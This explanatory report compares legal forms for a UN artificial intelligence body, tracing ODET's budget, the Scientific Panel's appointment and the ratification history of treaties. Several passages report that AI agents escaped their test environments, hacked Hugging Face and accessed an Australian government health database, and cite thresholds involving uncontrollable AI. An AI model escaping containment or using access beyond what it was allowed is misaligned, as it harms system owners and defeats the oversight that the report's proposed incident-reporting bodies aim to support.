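# Legal forms for a United Nations AI body: Secretariat office, specialized agency or related organization

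## The three legal forms and why an AI body needs one

Governments that want a body for artificial intelligence (AI) linked to the United Nations (UN) can choose from three main legal forms. The body can be an office inside the UN Secretariat, the organization's permanent staff. It can be a specialized agency, a separate organization with its own treaty, such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Or it can be a related organization, which also has its own treaty but has a different kind of agreement with the UN. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The choice of form determines how long the body takes to set up, who hires and dismisses its head, who pays for it, and whether any government has to give it information.

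### The UN's principal organs

The United Nations is based on its Charter, a 1945 treaty whose Article 7 sets up six principal organs. In the General Assembly, each of the 193 member states has one vote. The Assembly approves the UN budget, but outside the UN's own affairs it can mostly only make recommendations. The Security Council has fifteen members, five of them with a veto, and its decisions on threats to peace under Chapter VII bind every member state. The Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) coordinates economic and social work, including that of the specialized agencies. The Trusteeship Council has had no territories to supervise since 1994. The International Court of Justice settles disputes between states. The Secretariat works under the Secretary-General and carries out what the political organs decide. Article 7 also permits subsidiary organs, which principal organs create to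 help with their work.

None of the UN's six principal organs is dedicated to technology. An AI body therefore has to be placed under one of them, or be set up outside the UN by its own treaty and make an agreement with the UN.

### Three forms, three questions

Three questions separate the forms: what creates the body, who its members are, and whom it reports to.

| Form | What creates it | Its members | Whom it reports to |
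|---|---|---|---|
| Secretariat office | A decision within the UN, by the Secretary-General or the General Assembly | None of its own | The Secretary-General |
| Specialized agency | A founding treaty, then an agreement with the UN under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter | States that join the treaty | Its own governing body, with regular reports to ECOSOC |
| Related organization | A founding treaty, then an agreement with the UN outside those articles | States that join the treaty | Its own governing body, and UN organs where the agreement provides for it |

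A Secretariat office has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, sign contracts or go to court in its own name. The UN does those things for it. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which has covered AI since January 2025, is a Secretariat office.

A subsidiary organ of the General Assembly has somewhat more freedom. UNCITRAL's *Establishment of the Advisory Centre within the United Nations System*, a paper from the secretariat of the UN's trade-law commission, gives the example of the Technology Bank for the Least Developed Countries. The Assembly created the bank by resolution in December 2016 and adopted a charter for it. Türkiye, the host country, provides much of its money. States did not have to ratify anything, so they took on no new treaty duties towards the bank.

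Creating a specialized agency takes two steps. States first negotiate and ratify a founding treaty, which gives the organization its own organs, powers, membership and budget rules. ECOSOC then negotiates an agreement with the new organization, and the General Assembly approves it. UNCITRAL counts fifteen such agencies. UN staff and financial rules do not apply to them automatically, but an agency may adopt them. Most follow the UN's common system of pay and benefits.

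Article 57 also restricts subject matter, covering only organizations with wide international responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields". A body that tracked AI failures in hospitals, banks and power grids would fit that description fairly well, but one that dealt mainly with AI-enabled weapons would fit it badly.

Organizations outside those fields can use the third form. The founding treaty also comes first, but the relationship agreement that follows does not depend on Articles 57 and 63. The Secretary-General and the head of the organization typically sign it, and the General Assembly and the organization's governing body then adopt it. Such agreements usually cover attendance at each other's meetings, exchange of documents and cooperation between the two staffs. They may also provide for reports to the General Assembly or notifications to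 the Security Council.

"Related organization" is a working label that does not appear in the Charter. UNCITRAL applies it to bodies including the IAEA, the International Criminal Court, the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Organization for Migration and the secretariat of the UN climate convention. Their work ranges from inspections and criminal trials to trade rules and help for migrants. The paper acknowledges that their agreements differ so much that general features are hard to identify. UN offices also disagree on which organizations belong to the UN family. UNOG, the UN's office in Geneva, states that the WTO is not a specialized agency and is "not part of the United Nations system", though the two cooperate.

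A proposal for "a related organization for AI" is therefore vague until its supporters draft a treaty and an agreement. The IAEA, which reports to both the General Assembly and the Security Council, is one of several models.

### What an AI body might do, and the power each task needs

The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), produced by a group of more than 40 UN entities, contains one of several lists of possible tasks for an AI body. The list covers scientific assessment, norm-setting, monitoring and enforcement, help for countries that lack capacity, and coordination within the UN. The paper found no single institutional design that would suit all of these. Five tasks matter most for the choice of legal form, and each needs more legal power than the one before: coordinating, assessing, receiving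 incident reports, warning, and verifying.

Coordination needs the least legal authority. Someone has to know what each UN entity is doing on AI, call meetings and prevent duplication. A small staff with a mandate from the Secretary-General is enough, because governments do not have to give anything they have not already agreed to give.

Assessment needs little more, at least while it relies on published research. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, experts review the literature and governments receive the result. But companies hold much of the important evidence about AI, and a panel without a right to that evidence depends on what they choose to share.

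An AI body can start receiving incident reports once governments have an address to send them to. Any of the three legal forms would work for voluntary reporting, but compulsory reporting requires a legal duty, which a Secretariat office cannot create by requesting reports. That duty usually comes from a treaty that states have ratified. A Chapter VII decision of the Security Council could also bind states, though any permanent member could veto it.

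Warning other governments also makes the body's work more politically sensitive. A warning may embarrass the state where the incident began, damage a company, or reveal a weakness to attackers before anyone has fixed it. The body needs rules on what it may pass on, to whom, and whether the reporting state can stop it. Its head also needs enough protection to issue a warning that a powerful member dislikes.

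Verification is the highest level, at which the body itself checks whether a report is true or a state has kept a promise. To do this, it needs access to records, staff, computer systems or data centres, and states must consent to that access, usually in detail and in advance. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination looked to aviation, shipping and nuclear energy for lessons on monitoring, but cautioned that AI is far more decentralized than those fields.

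### The 2024 answer: a small office

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of experts to consider, among other things, the functions, form and timeline of a possible international AI agency. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the group had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity for twelve months.

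*Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out in September 2024. Its seventh recommendation was a "light and agile" AI office within the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. The office would support the other bodies proposed in the report, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. It would also keep in touch with companies, universities and civil society, and advise the Secretary-General on AI, but it would have no power to inspect or compel.

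The reasons were largely practical. One office would cost less than separate support for each new process. It could borrow staff from specialized agencies and use existing funding and administrative procedures. It would have connections across the UN system without belonging to any one part of it. The group had also asked what the UN could realistically achieve within a year, which leaves little time for a new treaty.

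The larger option was an agency that could monitor, verify and enforce. Based on its consultations, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI reported that the case for such an agency had "not been made thus far" and that member states had shown little appetite for an expensive new organization. Neither finding shows that such an agency would fail. The report was a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point in it.

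The group examined the models that supporters of an agency cite and found limits in each. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, much of them under state control, whereas the most powerful AI capabilities span industry and states. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the group expected AI weapons to be neither. Civil aviation and shipping are easy to separate from their military counterparts, which is not true of general-purpose AI. The group also pointed to bodies that work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 against money-laundering, relies on peer review and on the reputational damage to countries that ignore its recommendations. That precedent challenges the assumption that an effective body must have a treaty, although reputational pressure works best when outsiders can see who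 has failed to comply, and they often cannot when an AI incident is hidden.

The report left a door open. If risks became more serious and more concentrated, member states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI named possible thresholds for such a move:

- the prospect of AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
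- signs of "superintelligence", which the group did not see in the systems of 2024

The functions it sketched for a future agency included setting safety standards, monitoring dangerous systems, investigating reported incidents, verifying compliance and coordinating emergency responses.

The thresholds have a weakness as triggers because the report gave nobody the job of declaring that one had been crossed. It left any decision to start a formal process to member states. "The prospect of" uncontrollable systems is also vague enough that one government could consider the condition met while another considered it remote. The group recognized that a response that waits for a clear threat may come too late, because AI systems are fast and opaque. It proposed that experts should monitor the risk, with the scientific panel commissioning research on the question.

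That was the position in 2024, but events in 2026 have reopened the question. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It also recounts that in September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI.

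### A test case: reporting incidents and warning others

Of the five tasks, incident reporting has drawn some of the most specific requests. At the Security Council meeting on 23 September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared mechanism for reporting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted systems to report and classify incidents quickly and accurately. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed notification of incidents that matter for global security, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

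Guterres took up the theme two months later at a summit in Barbados. He said openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He also wanted states to develop a wider framework for AI risks within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models among the framework's elements. These elements describe what an institution should do but leave its legal form open.

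Suppose governments create a body to receive reports of serious AI incidents from states and to warn other states. Here, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm. A 2026 case shows who would be involved. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of the Council meeting that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. The Australian authorities can examine the database, but OpenAI, an American company, has the records of what its agent did, and the United States government is best placed to make the company produce them. Every other government with a similar database would want to know how the agent got in.

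The legal form of an AI body matters mainly when a government does not want to report an incident. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed that states use the policy dialogue to share, voluntarily, incidents that had "stretched or exceeded" the capacity of their agencies. A government in that position has a reason to report, because it needs help. The government of the country where the system was built may have no such reason, particularly if the harm occurred abroad. This voluntary exchange needs no new organization. The advisory body's report also listed receiving and investigating incident reports among the functions of a possible future agency, which it did not yet recommend creating.

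Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested to the Council that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. A body whose members are states cannot normally order a company to do this, but its treaty can require members to obtain the traces under their own laws and pass them on.

### Four tests for comparing the forms

**Speed of creation** is the time between a political decision and the day the body can receive its first report. For a treaty organization, this includes negotiating the treaty and waiting for enough states to ratify it to bring it into force. Ratification took about four years for the International Criminal Court, from 1998 to 2002, according to UNCITRAL.

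**Independence** depends on who appoints the head and staff, who may give them instructions, and who can remove them. In the incident case, it affects whether the head can warn other governments when the state concerned objects.

**Budget control** covers both who sets the budget and who pays for it, since these are not always the same. Members owe assessed contributions under an agreed scale, while voluntary contributions are up to donors, who often tie them to a stated purpose. UNCITRAL observes that reliance on voluntary money makes it harder for UN funds and programmes to plan for the long term. This is a serious problem for a warning service, which has to keep staff on duty even in years without an emergency.

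An AI body has **authority to demand information** if states have a legal duty to report to it, answer its follow-up questions or admit its inspectors. That duty has to come from a treaty or another binding decision, because neither separate legal personality nor a seat at UN meetings creates it. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so an AI body could have strong powers under its treaty and still be unable to demand information from the governments of the countries where the leading AI companies have their headquarters.

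## Creating an office inside the UN Secretariat

An office inside the Secretariat is usually the quickest of the three forms to create, because no government has to ratify a treaty. It still takes several decisions, mostly about money and posts, and the office can end up with a broad mandate and very few staff. ODET is the nearest example for AI. It opened 101 days after governments asked for a proposal, but the General Assembly approved none of the ten new posts the Secretary-General requested for it.

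### What the Secretary-General can set up alone

The Charter lets the Secretary-General begin some work without a new resolution. Article 97 makes the Secretary-General the UN's chief administrative officer, and Article 101 gives them the power to appoint staff under General Assembly regulations. They can therefore name an envoy, convene a group of advisers or assign a small team to a subject, as long as donors pay or existing staff have the time.

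ODET grew out of such an arrangement. According to *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), Guterres announced in a 2018 strategy that he intended to appoint a technology envoy. A June 2019 report by a panel on digital cooperation and the Secretary-General's 2020 "road map" set out what the envoy would do, and the first envoy took office in 2021.

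Donors funded the envoy's office, giving about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions between January 2021 and 20 November 2024. More than three-fifths of this came from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. At the end of November 2024, the office had nine people, including three junior experts, and two vacant positions.

An AI incident desk could start the same way. Within weeks, the Secretary-General could assign two or three people to it, publish an address for reports and ask donors for money. The desk would then depend on grants, because the General Assembly must approve permanent posts on the regular budget, which member states fund through assessed contributions. In a text on the 2026 budget, the UN General Assembly (2026) reaffirmed its role in approving posts and money through the Fifth Committee, where all member states negotiate the UN budget.

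The Secretary-General also cannot create a subsidiary organ of the Assembly, because Article 22 gives that power to the Assembly. A subsidiary organ has its own members, who may be governments or outside experts. It relies on an office, made up of UN staff who work for the Secretary-General, to arrange its meetings and prepare its papers. In the incident case, the staff who answer the phone at night would belong to an office, while a group of governments that met twice a year to agree on reporting rules could be a subsidiary organ.

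### The mandate and the cost estimate

The formal procedure begins with a mandate, usually a paragraph in an Assembly resolution that asks the Secretary-General to take on a task. The legal basis is Article 98 of the Charter, under which the Secretary-General performs the functions that the Assembly and other principal organs entrust to the post.

ODET's mandate came from the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that the Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to resolution 79/1, the Pact for the Future. In the Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to consult them and then submit a proposal for an office during the same Assembly session. The proposal had to include details of "operational functions, structure, location, mandate renewal, resources and staffing", according to the text reproduced in the United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 10*.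 The Assembly would vote later on whether to create the office, once it knew the cost.

Under rule 153 of the General Assembly's rules of procedure, a committee may recommend a resolution that involves spending only if the Secretary-General has supplied a cost estimate. The Assembly may not vote on the resolution until the Fifth Committee has had a chance to state its effect on the budget. For example, the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution on military AI on 6 November 2024 by 165 votes to 2. Six days later, the Fifth Committee had a cost statement, the UN Secretary-General's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

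These statements include a section on "absorption", which means paying for new work out of money the Assembly has already approved for something else. In one, the United Nations estimated the cost of webcasts and videoconferences at $51,900 and could not identify other activities to give up. The Fifth Committee often asks for absorption anyway. A UN General Assembly document from the same session records the committee's advice that "every effort should be made to absorb" the $61,400 in extra costs from a disarmament resolution. Sponsors of an AI office who accept such wording to win votes may get a mandate without any money.

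The Pact for the Future was too large for a short statement of its costs. On 21 September 2024, the day before the Pact was adopted, the Secretariat warned member states that 16 of the Pact's paragraphs, including five in the Compact, would cost money. The full estimate followed on 8 November in the Secretary-General's *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), which has the same title as ACABQ's later review.

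The Secretary-General requested $2,691,700 for ODET for 2025, about 86% of it for salaries. Six of the sixteen planned posts already existed in the envoy's office and would move from donor funding to the regular budget. The other ten were new and included a director, policy researchers and staff to coordinate with other UN bodies. Most of the office would be in New York, with a smaller team in Geneva, where many UN agencies that work on technology have headquarters or offices.

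The 2025 figure was lower than the office's normal running cost because the Secretariat assumed that the new posts would be vacant for half the year during recruitment, and so budgeted only half their cost. Its estimate for 2026 was $3,436,900, 28% more than for 2025. The 2026 figure is the better one for comparing an office with a treaty organization.

### ACABQ and the Fifth Committee

The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ) examines the estimate next. Its expert members question Secretariat officials and then advise the General Assembly. Their advice does not bind governments, but it gives Fifth Committee delegates a starting point, often with a lower figure than the estimate.

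ACABQ asked about ODET's purpose as much as its cost. When it asked what counted as an "emerging technology", the Secretariat replied that the UN had no single definition. ACABQ also asked what the office would add to existing arrangements. The Secretariat listed several existing arrangements, including an inter-agency working group on AI that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, have supported since 2020. But it argued that no existing entity had a broad enough mandate to coordinate work on the Compact.

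In its report of 16 December 2024, ACABQ supported the six conversions but advised against all ten new posts "at this stage". It also recommended cutting the requests for consultants and travel by a tenth. It called for a full mapping of the UN's coordination mechanisms, to avoid "duplication and overlap", and for a better explanation of what the policy and research staff would do. The office could propose a revised structure in the next budget.

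The Fifth Committee had little time to discuss this. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future* records that the British delegate was disappointed by the size of ACABQ's cuts. The American delegate supported the Pact and its annexes but regretted that the report came so late in the session. Delegates agreed, as an exception, to work from ACABQ's report in English only, and the European Union complained about the missing translations. Such short notice favours ACABQ's figures, because a delegation that wants more money has only a few days to build support for a different number.

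### The vote and ODET's share of the money

Under Article 18 of the Charter, budgetary questions require a two-thirds majority of members present and voting. Most budget texts pass without a vote after the Fifth Committee reaches consensus, but any member can call for a vote. On 24 December 2024, for instance, a request for the UN agency for Palestine refugees passed by 105 to 5 in the committee and by 125 to 8 in the full Assembly, according to the United Nations' *Administrative and Budgetary Committee (Fifth Committee)*.

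ODET was approved more easily. On the same day, the Assembly adopted resolution 79/258 without a vote, according to the catalogue record for the UN General Assembly's *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024). One section of the resolution established the office and gave it six posts from 1 January 2025.

The UN General Assembly approved $1,543,000 for ODET as part of its funding for the Compact. This was separate from the funding for the Pact, which it approved in an earlier paragraph of the same section. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, correctly reported that the Fifth Committee had approved $2.9 million of the $8.5 million requested for the Pact, along with seven new posts. None of that money went to ODET, and the posts were for the UN's political affairs department.

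| Purpose | Requested for 2025 | Approved for 2025 | New posts requested | New posts approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | $2,691,700 | $1,543,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Other work under the Compact | $598,700 | $176,900 | 1 | 0 |
| Rest of the Pact for the Future | $5,183,600 | $2,920,500 | 22 | 7 |
| Total | $8,474,000 | $4,640,400 | 33 | 7 |

The sums exclude staff assessment, an internal tax on UN salaries that the budget shows separately. ODET received 57% of its request, slightly more than the 55% for the whole package.

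The envoy's office had raised an average of about $1.4 million a year from donors, so the Assembly's $1.5 million did not make the office much larger. But the money now came from a budget that all member states pay for, which funded posts for ODET's head, four professional staff and one administrative assistant. The office could still raise voluntary contributions, though the Secretariat told ACABQ that it did not presume existing agreements with donors would continue.

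### Recruitment, and two ways of counting the time

Once the Assembly has approved posts, the Secretary-General has to fill them. Article 101 makes efficiency, competence and integrity the main criteria, and also calls for recruitment from as wide a range of countries as possible. For an entirely new office, this step can take longer than the budget negotiation. ODET avoided most of this recruitment because all six converted posts were already filled. UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025) described the opening on 1 January 2025 as a transition from the envoy's office, and the envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stayed on as head.

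The office opened 101 days after the Compact. The Secretary-General took the first 47 days to consult governments and publish a proposal. ACABQ reported 38 days later, and the Assembly voted 8 days after that, 8 days before the opening. The timing helped, because the Compact dated from September and the Fifth Committee settles the next year's budget in December. An office mandated in February might wait most of a year for funding, unless the Secretary-General found a donor or the Fifth Committee took up the request at one of its shorter spring sessions.

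The office took much longer to create if the count starts with the first proposals. It opened about five and a half years after the panel report of June 2019 and more than six years after the 2018 strategy. During that time the Secretary-General worked out the envoy's functions, found donors and hired staff, and governments negotiated the Compact. The short count measures how long the UN needs to turn an existing team into a permanent office once governments have agreed to have one.

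How soon an incident desk could open depends on where governments put it. ODET already has a head, an administrative assistant and contacts with governments and companies, so a desk inside ODET could follow the short timetable and open in January 2028 if the Assembly adopted a clear mandate in September 2027. A separate office would need its own head and staff, and recruitment alone would add about six months if it took as long as the Secretariat assumes for ODET's new posts.

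### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The Compact also promised an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel is an expert body with 40 members, and the Dialogue is a recurring meeting of governments and others. Neither needed a treaty, but both took far longer to set up than ODET, which had the same starting date.

Most of the extra time went on terms of reference, the rules for what a body does and who sits on it. Consultations with member states began in January 2025 (United Nations, *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*, 2025). By 17 July negotiators had reached a fourth revision, which limited both the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters (United Nations, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, 2025). The General Assembly adopted the final text, resolution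 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025, eleven months after the Compact (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, 2025).

Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN remained relevant. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, also supported the text but warned that the group's flexibility did not mean it had dropped its demands on capacity-building. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports both statements.

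Choosing the members took almost six more months. The call for candidates ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025, according to the timeline in UN ODET's *News and Resources*. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026) reports that ODET, ITU and UNESCO reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General announced a list of 40 on 4 February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. In a typical division of labour, ODET's staff helped to review the candidates, but only the Assembly could appoint them.

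The Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February, this time by a vote. The United States requested a recorded vote and called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee's links with state institutions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

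The United States opposed the appointments but could not stop them, because no state has a veto in the Assembly. Its opposition broke the consensus of August 2025 after less than six months, and many of the companies whose evidence the Panel needs are based in the United States.

The Panel met for the first time on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It published a preliminary report on 1 July, to be presented at the first Dialogue, which UN ODET had scheduled for 6 and 7 July in Geneva. The appointment of members came almost 17 months after the Compact, and the Dialogue more than 21 months after it.

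The Panel differed from ODET because governments had more to settle. With ODET, a small office under the Secretary-General, they had little to dispute except its budget and its overlap with other bodies. With the Panel, they also had to agree on its scope, regional balance, selection method and 40 individual names. A subsidiary organ for AI incidents would raise the same issues and some harder ones, such as whether a state could judge an incident that began on its own territory. Its supporters should allow a year or two to set it up, and start with an office if they need reports sooner.

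### How this route goes wrong

Vague mandates are the most common problem, partly because vague wording helps a text pass. Member states wanted ODET's mandate to stay flexible as technology changed, and the phrase "emerging technologies" allowed this. But it also made the office's workload hard to estimate, which weakened the case for new posts. A mandate that only called for closer cooperation on AI incidents would have the same weakness. ACABQ could more easily estimate the cost of a mandate that specified who may report incidents, what staff must do with a report, how quickly they must warn other governments and whether they work at night.

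ODET's current mandate does not fill this gap. The office lists five functions: advising UN leaders on technology, promoting digital cooperation, organizing policy dialogue, coordinating UN bodies and following up on the Compact. None mentions receiving incident reports or issuing warnings. The Secretary-General could probably treat a voluntary reporting address as part of the office's role as a contact point for governments. A permanent desk with its own staff would need a new decision, and reporting to it would still be voluntary.

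Disputes over duplication are harder to avoid, because AI touches the work of most UN agencies. The Secretariat listed twelve entities with a role in digital cooperation, including WHO, ITU and the World Intellectual Property Organization. The Secretariat told ACABQ that ODET would do "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight", which reassured the agencies that the new office would not give them orders. That arrangement could cause delay in an emergency. If an AI system failed in hospitals in several countries, both WHO and the incident desk might expect to issue the warning, and neither would have authority over the other. The mandate, or an agreement between the two, would have to specify beforehand which one does so. ACABQ is likely to ask for a map of existing reporting channels, so the sponsors could prepare one before they draft the resolution.

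An office can also open without enough staff to do its job, which is the most serious failure for a warning service. Because a week has 168 hours, keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least four full-time staff, or five or six allowing for leave and illness. ODET was allocated only six regular-budget posts, including its head and administrative assistant. An incident desk with that allocation could receive reports during office hours, but could not guarantee that someone would read those arriving at night or on weekends.

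More posts may come later, though governments should not count on them. In a foreword to the 2026 budget proposal, the United Nations listed additional resources for ODET among its increases. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 billion budget for 2026 reflects deep cuts* reports that the final budget brought deep cuts across the organization. It would be safer to write the minimum number of duty staff into the mandate. Fifth Committee delegates could still refuse the money, but they would know that the desk would then close at night.

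## Founding a specialized agency by treaty

An organization must exist before the UN can make it a specialized agency, so its supporters spend most of their time on the founding treaty. WHO's treaty took under two years from signature to enter into force, and the UN maritime organization's took ten. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed in 2025, had a signed treaty within a year. WAICO is not a specialized agency, but it has begun the same way, and it illustrates the benefits and limits of requiring very few ratifications.

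### From a call for negotiations to a signed text

Article 59 of the Charter requires the UN to start negotiations, "where appropriate", for new specialized agencies that its economic and social aims require. ECOSOC can call an international conference for this purpose, as it did for health and shipping in the 1940s. States can also begin without the UN. The Universal Postal Union was founded in 1874 and linked to the UN by an agreement of 4 July 1947, which Universal Postal Union (1966) lists as an annex to the union's constitution. When the UN calls a conference, it normally invites every member state. A government that starts without the UN can choose its partners and move faster, but it may later have to persuade the states it left out to join.

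A small group usually writes the first draft. For WHO, sixteen experts met in Paris in March and April 1946, and a conference of governments in New York took up their draft in June. Representatives of 61 states signed the constitution on 22 July, less than five weeks after the conference opened. Negotiations on the high seas treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, took far longer. They began in 2004 and led to the adoption of the text in June 2023, according to Xinhua's *中国交存《海洋生物多样性协定》批准书* (2025).

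WHO's founders were largely merging the work of older health bodies, an advantage that the founders of an AI agency would not have. A treaty limited to incident reports could still be fairly short, but delegates would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which government reports it, and what other governments may do with the report. If the treaty also covered inspections, delegates would have to negotiate access to companies and data centres as well.

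At the end, the conference adopts the text. By default, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Negotiators usually try for consensus, because a state that loses the vote can decline to join the treaty.

Signing a treaty normally commits a state to very little. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet owe contributions or reports. A treaty can allow governments to join by signature alone, as China and the United Kingdom did with WHO in July 1946, but most governments need domestic approval before they can join.

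### Ratification, and what can happen in the meantime

Each state ratifies a treaty under its own constitution. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 of 100 can block it. Congress can also authorize membership in an organization through an ordinary joint resolution, as it did for WHO in June 1948. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify.

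After domestic approval, a government usually still has to deposit a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the official or government that counts the ratifications. China's legislature approved the high seas treaty on 28 October 2025, and according to Xinhua the government deposited its ratification on 15 December, 48 days later.

The treaty takes effect once the required number of states, sometimes including particular states, have ratified it, though there may be a further waiting period. The high seas treaty needed 60 ratifications and then 120 days, according to the High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*. It received its sixtieth ratification on 19 September 2025, almost exactly two years after it opened for signature, and entered into force on 17 January 2026.

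In the meantime, a preparatory commission can draft the rules of procedure, the first budget and the staff regulations. Some commissions also start the agency's work before it legally exists. The states that signed WHO's constitution set up an Interim Commission of eighteen members on the same day, and the UN lent it money. It took over the exchange of information about epidemics from the older health bodies, and in 1947 it helped to get supplies to Egypt during a cholera outbreak.

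An AI agency could copy this arrangement. On the day they signed the treaty, governments could give an interim commission a small duty staff, an address for incident reports and permission to circulate warnings. Reporting would be voluntary until the treaty took effect, and the commission would need loans or donations. But governments would have a warning service while their parliaments debated ratification.

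Once the treaty is in force, the members hold their first conference, where they elect a head, adopt a budget and decide how to share the cost. WHO's first assembly opened in Geneva on 24 June 1948, eleven weeks after its constitution took effect. The maritime organization's first assembly opened in January 1959, almost ten months after its treaty took effect in March 1958.

### The agreement with the UN

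At this point the body is an international organization but not yet a specialized agency. Article 63 allows ECOSOC to conclude an agreement with it but does not require one, so even an organization in a field listed in Article 57 has to convince a majority of ECOSOC's 54 members. The General Assembly and the organization's own governing body also have to approve the agreement, and no state has a veto at any of these stages.

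An agency's agreement with the UN can be ready long before the agency is. The General Assembly approved WHO's agreement in November 1947, almost five months before WHO's constitution took effect, and WHO's first assembly accepted it the following July. The General Assembly approved the maritime organization's agreement in November 1948, but more than ten years passed before there was an organization that could accept it. In both cases, governments worked on the link with the UN while they were still setting up the organization, and an AI agency's supporters could do the same.

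Specialized agency status lets a body attend UN meetings and propose items for their agendas. The General Assembly can also allow it to ask the International Court of Justice for legal opinions. A 1947 convention gives a specialized agency's staff and property legal protection in the states that have agreed to apply it to that agency.

### Membership is separate from the UN's

States join specialized agencies separately from the UN. Liechtenstein is a UN member that has not joined WHO, and the Cook Islands belong to WHO but not the UN. Switzerland joined WHO in 1947 and the UN in 2002. States can also leave an agency and remain in the UN. The United States' withdrawal from WHO took effect in January 2026, a year after it gave notice.

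An agency's treaty binds only the states that join it, even if every UN member votes in the General Assembly to approve the agency's relationship agreement. Suppose an AI agency's treaty required members to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Australia joined but the United States did not. After an incident like the one at the Australian health statistics database, Australia would have to report what it found in its own systems, but the American government would have no duty to obtain OpenAI's records or pass them on.

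The treaty could still reach some foreign companies indirectly. Members could promise to require incident reports from any company that sells AI services in their territory, wherever it is based. The European Union already requires such reports from providers of the most capable general-purpose models on its market. A company might comply to keep its customers, but the requirement would work less well for an incident inside a laboratory before the system is on sale.

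### Twenty months for health, ten years for shipping

To enter into force, WHO's constitution needed ratification by any 26 UN members, a bare majority of the 51 that belonged when the conference met. Non-members such as Switzerland could join but did not count towards the 26. The constitution entered into force on 7 April 1948. The United States, which had supported the project from the start, joined on 21 June, three days before the first assembly.

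The convention for what is now the International Maritime Organization dates from 6 March 1948. It needed fewer states to take effect, only 21, but seven of them had to have at least one million gross tons of shipping each. This condition made sense because an organization for ship safety would achieve little without the main shipping countries. The United Kingdom accepted the convention in 1949 and the United States in 1950, but it took effect only on 17 March 1958, when Japan joined.

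| Treaty | Signed or opened for signature | Threshold | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO constitution | 22 July 1946 | 26 UN members | 7 April 1948 | 20 months |
| Maritime convention | 6 March 1948 | 21 states, seven of them with at least one million gross tons of shipping each | 17 March 1958 | 10 years |
| High seas treaty | 20 September 2023 | 60 states, then 120 days | 17 January 2026 | 28 months |
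| WAICO agreement | 16 July 2026 | 3 states | Pending in November 2026 | – |

The delay was due partly to the tonnage condition and partly to objections from several shipping countries about what the organization might do. Few opposed the convention's provisions on safety, but it also covered discrimination and unfair practices in commercial shipping, and shipowners did not want an international body involved in their business. Norway, Sweden and Denmark joined only after the convention was in force, and warned that they might leave if the organization moved into commercial matters. The tonnage condition gave such objections more weight because the convention could not take effect until enough countries with large fleets had joined. If the only requirement had been 21 member states, the others could have started without the objectors.

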